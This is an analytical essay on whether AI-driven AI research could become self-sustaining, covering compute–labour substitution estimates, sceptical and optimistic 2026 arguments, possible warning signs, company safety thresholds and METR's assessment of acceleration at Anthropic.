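K is the computing power for research, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

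Above 1, a software explosion requires the familiar condition that λ exceed β. Below 1, the condition is far stricter, because software would explode only if a constant human staff could already make progress accelerate without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company should buy more of it per employee, and the size of that response shows how easily one can replace the other. Simply comparing computing power with staff gave an estimate of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace chips.

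Their other version counts experiments instead of computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need tests near the size of the best current models, which keep growing. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than salaries, even though computing has become cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

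The table shows how much difference this makes when the number of chips is fixed and chips and labour start with equal weight. The value of 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's checks.

| Researchers | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 0.89 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 100 times as many | 35 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 10,000 times as many | About 3,200 | 30 | 1 |
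| No limit | No limit | About 325 | 1 |

Neither main estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and some salaries come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the version based on experiments. The simpler version is also fragile, since its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the supposedly decisive value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

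The middle column suggests that this value matters less in practice than in theory. A ceiling of 325 times today's research effort would rule out singular growth but still allow an enormous burst. In practice, it matters more how soon the shortage of experiments starts to slow research, which depends partly on what AI researchers learn to do. If they became better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, they could run more useful tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant.

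### The parts that AI does not speed up

A chip shortage is one example of a more general limit. AI may improve some parts of development enormously and leave the rest unchanged, which produces the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The same can happen to generation time. Suppose a company spends two months on programming and analysis, one month waiting for experiments and three months training each new model. If AI makes the programming and analysis a hundred times faster, the cycle shrinks from six months to just over four. Progress speeds up by nearly half, then settles at the new pace. During the speedup, each generation would take less time than the last, as it would at the start of a singularity.

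Progress could speed up again if AI then learned to shorten the training run. Each speedup is permanent, but progress keeps accelerating only if AI keeps finding new parts of the cycle to shorten.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement in language models is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Writing in March, he expected coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, because they make large training runs much easier to engineer and manage. He was less sure which tasks models would master beyond programming and operating a computer through typed commands.

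### Research judgement

Deciding which experiments are worth running could become more important as the other parts of research get cheaper. A modest difference in judgement can matter a great deal when a company has enough computing power for only one large experiment. Suppose it picks from eight proposals by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so the best proposal has to win three comparisons. If the company judges each pair correctly 80% of the time, it picks the best one 51% of the time. At 60% accuracy it picks the best one only 22% of the time, while choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. If the company had enough computing power to run all eight, its judgement would hardly matter. A shortage of computing power therefore does more harm when judgement is poor.

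The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that he and his colleagues found weaknesses in creativity and judgement when they gave AI agents open-ended research problems. Developers might overcome these weaknesses soon, so his main argument is a different one. He argues that people can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task, but much of research happens between such tasks, when somebody has to decide what the tasks should be and whether the results together show anything. He expects this work to remain a human bottleneck even if AI completes every specified task.

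Narayanan points to software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, and many people had expected this to cause an explosion in output. But he says companies release software moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much users have gained. He also worries that researchers who consult similar models will end up with similar ideas, so that the field learns less even though each researcher produces more.

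The precedent is a good reason to doubt that automating tasks changes everything at once, but it is weaker evidence about a company that improves AI itself. Users are slow to notice better software, whereas a developer benefits from a cheaper training method in its next training run. Even if people remained a bottleneck because they still had to do a tenth of the work, research could go up to ten times as fast.

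### Making more chips

A chip shortage that slowed the acceleration would ease if AI could help produce more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, classifies explosions by how much of this process AI improves.

| Type | What AI improves | Slow step |
|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | Algorithms, data and training methods | Training runs and large experiments |
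| AI-technology explosion | Software and the design of chips | Bringing new chips into production |
| Full-stack explosion | Software, chip design and the number of chips | Building factories and power stations |

The economic pressure behind the third type could be intense. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker. If the chip earned $20 an hour, it would cover its own costs and those of nine more chips. Investment in chip production would rise from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions, and AI companies would also put their AI workers to work on increasing production. Earnings per chip would presumably fall as chips became plentiful, but with margins that high, construction speed rather than money would limit production for many years.

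In one set of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as general AI, and the available supply grows by about 28% a year. If companies have twice as much as they need when general AI arrives, the software is ready in 12 years, but the computing power takes about 16. If they start with eight times as much as they need, there is enough computing power by the time the software is ready. The same software explosion could therefore be held up for years or not at all, depending on how many chips companies had already built for other reasons.

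A full-stack explosion would probably start slowly, but it has more room to grow than an explosion confined to software. It would also be hard to miss because it would involve new factories and power stations, whereas a software explosion could happen inside existing data centres.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, combines several of these brakes in the most detailed sceptical argument of 2026. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

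His estimate corresponds to a reproduction number between 0.1 and 0.2, so each improvement would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 further improvements on average. By the formula for the atomic pile, this feedback raises the total number of improvements by 11% to 25% over what people would have made without it.

Naam starts from the gap between benchmarks and real research. OpenAI's internal data suggest to him that AI can reliably automate only short pieces of the work. Impressive gains in capability also produce much smaller gains in research speed. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and companies need exponentially more money and computing power to keep up the same pace, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. If the feedback were strong enough to cause runaway progress, he would expect progress to be accelerating already, and in September he saw no sign of that.

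Naam extended the argument twice in the autumn. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubted that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. This is the crowding effect that λ represents. In November, he argued that the gap between benchmark estimates and the companies' internal results was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' charts implied. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

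The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that they found each unit of AI progress was getting more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But they also found that progress had accelerated, which contradicts one of Naam's points. Spending may have grown faster than the difficulty, in which case the acceleration is only weak evidence of feedback.

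### Replies to Naam

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved in the opposite direction. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in the three months to mid-November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever a computer can check their answers and they can practise thousands of times. Much of AI research has the same features, and it also rewards persistence and combining ideas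 from neighbouring fields.

Patel's comparison is a strong reply to the claim that AI can handle only short tasks, because the history of mathematics shows how quickly such a limit can disappear. It is a weaker reply to the claim about diminishing returns, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while a fair test of a new training method may need a large and expensive run. AI could match the best human researchers and still be unable to run enough experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on how much that would matter.

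Naam's data may also be a poor guide to the leading company. They come mainly from OpenAI and Google, and Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. METR, which has seen some of Anthropic's internal data, guesses that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration there. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, which leaves outsiders unable to judge. Naam and METR could both be right, because AI can account for most of an acceleration while the feedback stays below the threshold, provided that growing staff and computing power account for the rest.

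Even if Naam's estimate was correct in September, it describes the strength of the feedback only at that time. By his estimate, the strength would have to grow by a factor of 5 to 10 for the feedback to become self-sustaining. That would take 2.3 to 3.3 years if the strength doubled every year, and 17 to 24 years if it grew by 10% a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the strength is rising, but nobody has a reliable figure for how fast. Naam asks for better data and says he could become the latest in a long line of forecasters to underestimate AI.

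Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, takes no side on whether an explosion is coming and has begun to doubt that the AI safety debate should centre on it. He wrote in his introduction to the article that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. Ord's arithmetic supports him on the narrower point that speed can be dangerous without any feedback. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would still have to absorb a decade's worth of progress every year.

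## Which observations would show that the threshold is being crossed

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it obvious to everyone that artificial general intelligence is near. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. Advances in AI are more like the smoke, because someone can always argue that the latest feat was easier than it looked. He therefore expected people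 to keep disagreeing until very near the end.

He also expected outsiders to find out last. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he could predict the layer at which his pile would become critical, because by then his team had measured the pile's multiplication factor. If AI research is similar, a few people with a leading company's data might be able to predict the threshold while everyone else is still guessing.

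Grace (2021) replied that hardly any danger has an alarm of this kind, including fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed in the room even when a fire alarm rang. Concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA began with a few worried scientists and spread as evidence accumulated, without a single decisive event. She expects the same with AI. She also points out that people build fire alarms. They decide, long before there is any smoke, what should set off the alarm and what everyone must then do. Writing or following such a rule doesn't make anyone look frightened.

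Yudkowsky predicts that the signs will stay open to dispute almost to the end, and Grace predicts that more and more people will act on them anyway. The events of 2026 fit both predictions. Naam and Patel draw opposite conclusions from the year's progress, and several heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

Better data may not end such disagreements. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government and universities. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or an early plateau, and both groups could explain away contrary evidence. For instance, models' poor performance with a mouse and keyboard could mean that they lacked general intelligence, or only that they needed better software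 tools and would soon catch up. When AI took over more research tasks, participants disagreed about whether this was the start of an explosion or whether AI was using up the easy tasks.

The workshop report describes four ways automation might go. AI could multiply research productivity until progress explodes, or progress could speed up and then fizzle out as the returns to research fall. AI could automate some tasks while the remaining ones limit overall progress. Or people could keep discovering new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do. In the early years, all four involve more use of AI and faster research, so an observer needs signs that distinguish them.

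### Six candidate signs

The table compares six possible signs. An index point is one point on Epoch's capability index, equal to the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Sign | What it measures | Reading below the threshold | Reading above the threshold | What else could cause the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | How much programming people have handed over | Can be close to 100% | Can be well under 100% | Extra code that adds little to research |
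| Researcher uplift | How much faster researchers work with AI | Research effort rises by less than about 15% per index point | It rises by more than about 15% per index point | Optimistic staff, or more chips per researcher |
| Slope of a capability index | How fast models improve | Can be steady, falling or rising | Rises, unless a shortage of chips or staff hides it | More chips and staff, new training methods, a different mix of benchmarks |
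| Algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute | How little computing a given result needs | Without more staff or chips, each doubling takes longer | Without more staff or chips, each doubling takes less time | A run of easy improvements |
| Time between model generations | How long an improvement takes to go round the loop | Any length | Any length | Competition, or smaller updates |
| Progress when staff and compute stop growing | The feedback itself | Growth slows down | Growth keeps speeding up | Delayed benefits from earlier hiring and chips |

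Only the last sign measures the threshold directly, and no company has stopped growing for long enough for anyone to take that measurement. The time between generations is the least useful of the six, because it affects how quickly the effect of an improvement grows or dies away, but not which of the two happens. Public release dates could even mislead, since Toner and colleagues note that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if that model speeds up the company's research.

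Benchmarks of research ability could give earlier warning than any of these, because models gain an ability before companies rely on it. Toner and colleagues arrange such tests in four levels: engineering, experiments, new ideas and research strategy. The time that models take to master the lower levels may give some idea of when they will master the highest. In January 2026 the workshop report reported no known benchmarks for the top two levels. Even in engineering, a good score can overstate a model's usefulness. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of a popular programming benchmark.

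### Code and uplift

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every result needs a fixed amount of code, making coding instant would only double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code means that each result now comes with more of it. Researchers may be using the extra code to test ideas they would once have dropped, which helps only to the extent that those ideas are useful. AI could also write all the code without bringing research near the threshold. If coding took 30% of the time and everything else stayed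 the same, eliminating that time would make research about 1.4 times as fast.

Uplift is more informative, but its level matters less than how much it rises from one model to the next. Cunningham and colleagues use rough numbers in their three-factor condition to estimate the rise needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 6.5%, on a scale where each index point represents the same percentage gain. The product of the three factors then exceeds 1 if an extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

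Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain came while models improved by about 16 index points, which works out to about 9% per point. To average 15%, the uplift would have had to reach almost twelve times. A fourfold uplift is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold. A company where AI makes researchers only 1.2 times as productive could be above the threshold if a model one point better raised that to 1.4 times.

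Staff surveys are a weak way to measure any of this. METR (2026) reviewed the survey Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial to measure the benefit of extra capability. A company could run one by giving some researchers the new model and others the previous one.

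A better model also isn't necessarily better at improving models. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. A system can keep producing better agents with an improvement process that never changes, so the gains don't show that it has become better at improving agents.

An experiment could measure the feedback and the growing difficulty separately. Suppose a company gives last year's model last year's training code and a fixed amount of computing power, and the model makes the code 10% more efficient. This year's model, given the same code and computing power, makes it 11.2% more efficient, so it is 12% better at finding improvements. The company then gives last year's model this year's code, in which people and AI have already made many of the easy changes. The model achieves only 9%, so finding improvements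 has become 10% harder. If the two effects simply multiply, this year's model should improve this year's code by about 10.1%, slightly more than last year's model improved last year's code. In this invented example, the feedback just outweighs the growing difficulty.

This would be a small version of the match test and would not require freezing a whole company. But the company would have to repeat each run many times, because the result depends on differences of about one percentage point. The experiment would also leave out improvements that people and AI make together, and those whose value shows only in a large training run.

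### Why a steeper curve cannot decide

People most often point to the slope of a capability index, because outsiders can plot it. But the change in slope is too small to see at first. In the earlier example of research slightly above the threshold, successive doublings take 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months instead of a steady 6, so the third finishes only about five weeks early.

Measurement errors can easily hide gaps of this size. Overestimating efficiency by 10% makes progress look about 25 days ahead of where it is. A 20% error makes it look seven weeks ahead, which is more than the full difference after three doublings. Errors in AI measurements are often far larger, as the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon shows.

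Even a clear change of slope wouldn't reveal its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, notes that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. On this view, part of the acceleration came from companies moving computing power into a new kind of training, which they can't keep doing once that training has a large share. In November METR still found growth of about tenfold a year. That is some evidence against an early slowdown, but not against the explanation, since the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

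Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this problem because it measures what researchers can do with a given amount of computing power. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is a small example. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on the same hardware, and METR has sorted the improvements into those by people and those by AI agents. But some methods pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

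C = min(A, T) · T

Capability C depends on training compute T and algorithm quality A, but only the smaller of A and T counts in the first factor. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the company has more chips.

If AI research worked like this, progress would stall soon after a company stopped adding chips, however good its AI researchers were. But the result of such a freeze could also be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they knew larger runs were coming. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for different methods.

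### Slow recovery as a warning

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed warning signs that ecosystems, the climate and other complex systems may share before an abrupt change. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from a disturbance. A healthy lake soon clears after a storm stirs it up, but a lake that is close to turning permanently murky clears slowly because the processes that used to restore it have weakened.

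Fermi's pile behaved in the same way. If k is below one, a burst of extra neutrons shrinks to a fraction k of its size in each generation, so after n generations kⁿ of it remains. As k approaches one the burst takes longer to fade. Random disturbances also pile up, because each new one arrives before the earlier ones have gone. If each generation gets a random push of typical size 1, the overall swings have a typical size of

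1 / √(1 − k²)

| k | Generations until half of a disturbance is gone | Typical size of the swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 |

In AI research, a disturbance might be an unusually good idea or a one-off increase in computing power. Far below the threshold, the pace of progress would soon return to its trend, but near the threshold the benefit would persist for many generations of models. This sign is attractive because it depends on how progress responds to a disturbance rather than on how fast progress is.

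An observer cannot tell from a handful of model generations whether k exceeds one. With ten generations and a true k of 0.9, the statistical error in an estimate of k is about 0.14, so an observer could not rule out a value above one. Short series also make k look smaller than it is. The usual estimate from those ten generations would typically be below 0.6, which would be falsely reassuring. To distinguish 0.9 from 0.99 reliably, an observer would need roughly a hundred generations, or fifty years if each takes six months.

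The warning also depends on a slow approach to the threshold. If better models raised k from 0.5 to 1.1 within three generations, there would be no long period of sluggish recovery to notice. Recovery is also harder to measure in AI research than in a lake, which has a normal state to return to. AI research is always changing, so an observer has to estimate what the trend would have been without the disturbance, which adds error.

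Companies could look for slow recovery in more frequent data, such as their weekly records of experiments and efficiency gains. They could also create a disturbance by tripling one team's computing power for a month, then measure how long its output stayed high afterwards. A hundred weeks of records would help with quick feedback loops, such as agents rewriting the software that directs other agents, but much less with feedback that has to wait for a new model.

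### What companies would have to publish

Without a direct test, researchers have to estimate the feedback from its parts, but AI companies keep most of the necessary figures private. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like the companies to release, and the table gives the main requests.

| Requested data | What outsiders know now | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
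| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Rough figures for staff and experiments, almost none for running AI | Growth of total research effort |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Evidence that large runs gain more | Whether better algorithms help without more chips |
| Performance of AI on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | Benchmarks and scattered examples | How much research AI adds |
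| Gain in productivity from a more capable model | Staff surveys of overall uplift | How strongly research effort responds to capability |

The answer to the first request could by itself change the conclusion. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5 times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 13%, and ten times a year, which would lower it to about 7% if research effort still tripled. The rough figure of 9% per index point is below the 15% and 13% thresholds but above the 7% threshold.

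Spending figures matter almost as much. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its research spending goes to running AI researchers, but suppose it is 5%, and that this spending keeps growing at that pace while the rest triples each year. Total research effort then grows faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If efficiency still only triples, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.73, and the threshold rises to about 21%.

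One proposal that would cost almost nothing is for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show whether a shortage of chips is about to weaken the feedback.

Toner and colleagues add signs from how a company runs day to day. The share of computing power given to experiments that AI designs would indicate how far managers trust its judgement. A switch from hiring junior engineers to hiring research scientists might mean the company expects AI to do the engineers' work. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, people will probably stay central to research even while it speeds up. These signs reflect real use of AI, but they tend to appear late. If research sped up quickly, people could lose their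 role in it before hiring changed.

Companies have reasons to withhold such data or to publish only the flattering parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Even full publication would not settle what the data show, because METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

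Toner and colleagues worry that outsiders might notice an acceleration inside a company only when its results appear in the world. Laws could require disclosure, but they also caution that companies already share some information with agencies informally, and a strict legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what the companies say. One option in the workshop report is two levels of reporting, with sensitive details for the government and a more general account for the public.

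### The lines that companies have drawn

Several companies have written something like Grace's built alarm into their safety policies, which name levels of AI research ability that require stronger safeguards. The table gives the level from Anthropic's July 2026 policy and those from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies.

| Company | Line | Self-sustaining point or earlier warning |
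|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Earlier warning |
| OpenAI, "High" | An effect like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Earlier warning |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI research scientist better than any person, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could fall on either side |
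| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Earlier warning |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Could fall on either side |

Lines defined by full automation do not mark the self-sustaining point, because AI systems doing research can run into diminishing returns just as people do. Lines defined by a speed do not mark it either, but the atomic-pile formula gives an idea of how far away it might be. Feedback with a reproduction number of k eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k), so a doubling needs a k of only 0.5 and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up needs 0.8. Both values are below 1, so a company could cross both lines and still see progress level off.

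Anthropic's line is better than a simple test of slope because it also has a condition about the cause. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. This rules out the most obvious false alarm, but it also makes the test harder to apply, because someone has to judge how much AI contributed.

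Allowing for different assumptions, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace of progress to double. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, the contribution of algorithms has to triple for the total to double.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, research labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She roughly estimates that by the time progress has run at double speed for several months, AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. So Anthropic's line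 may be an early warning of self-sustaining acceleration, but a company would cross it only after AI had transformed its researchers' work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls this line an "early warning threshold" and says Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed it in July. The uncertainty is large compared with the distance to the line. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. With the threshold at exactly 2, people will argue about whether it has been crossed, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

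A company's progress in the year or two after it crosses such a line would be more revealing than the crossing itself. Suppose feedback starts in a company whose outside inputs stay constant, and each generation's progress is measured in multiples of the original pace. If k is 0.6, the pace levels off at 2.5, like the neutrons in the earlier reactor example. If k is 1.1, it rises to 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 over three generations and keeps rising. Both paths cross the line at 2, but only the second is a self-sustaining acceleration. In practice, growing staff and computing power would blur the difference, so a company would have to subtract their contribution to tell which path it was on. None of the policies in the table uses that calculation as its trigger.

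## What the measurements of 2026 show

Much of the public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic, and until the autumn of 2026 most of it was self-reported. In the spring, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that he would expect powerful AI far sooner if this were true, and explained why he doubted it. He asked what question the staff had answered, how long they had spent on it, and what senior people such as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, believed. He also suggested that the company drop such surveys if it did not find them informative. In May, METR made a broader criticism, that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate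 research before fully automating it.

The eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day is a firmer figure than a survey result because a computer can count merged code. But the rise could mean either that writing code now takes far less effort and the extra code is worth little, or that it takes moderately less effort and the extra code is worth a lot. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. This suggests the extra code has some value but doesn't show how much.

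Anthropic's public risk report of August stated that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes it. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR read both versions and thought that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". It still agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning line.

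### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR read the private version as part of a larger study, which it published on 5 November. The most detailed public summary of its figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

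The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. They also learned when each model became available to most employees. This date is more useful than the public release date for studying feedback, because a model can start helping with research months before it is released, or even if it is never released.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

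The main public measurement behind this judgement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

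The evidence now favours a lasting increase in the pace of progress over a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, though the increase is much smaller than the steepest reading in April suggested. METR's estimate of 1.9, which includes another half-year of models, is very close to 1.86, the lower of Anthropic's two estimates in April. If progress had returned to the old rate after a single jump, the later models would have pulled the estimate down.

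Outsiders could not have seen this as clearly. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would also fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change. The unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend. Anthropic's published estimates also rose as it added models, from at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 in the document for one of its Haiku models and 1.9 in METR's study.

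Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the acceleration never happened, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. Models now score close to full marks on a growing share of the benchmarks in the index, so fewer tasks can distinguish the newest ones.

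### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers had told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

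Ruling out training compute does not rule out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into training that never became part of a public product. A company could expand such experiments quickly without speeding up the growth of its largest training runs.

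That gap is the basis of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them, since untested ideas are of little use. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both grow fourfold, software progress becomes four times as fast, but extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the acceleration and compute 45%. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says the main result does not depend on this formula.

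The extra computing power counts as an effect of AI if the question is why Anthropic sped up, because the company might not have bought the chips if its researchers had been slower. The match test excludes this effect by holding chips fixed. If Tadepalli is right, more than half of the measured acceleration might disappear in that test. This would weaken the case for an explosion driven by software alone, but one in which AI helps to pay for its own chips would still be possible.

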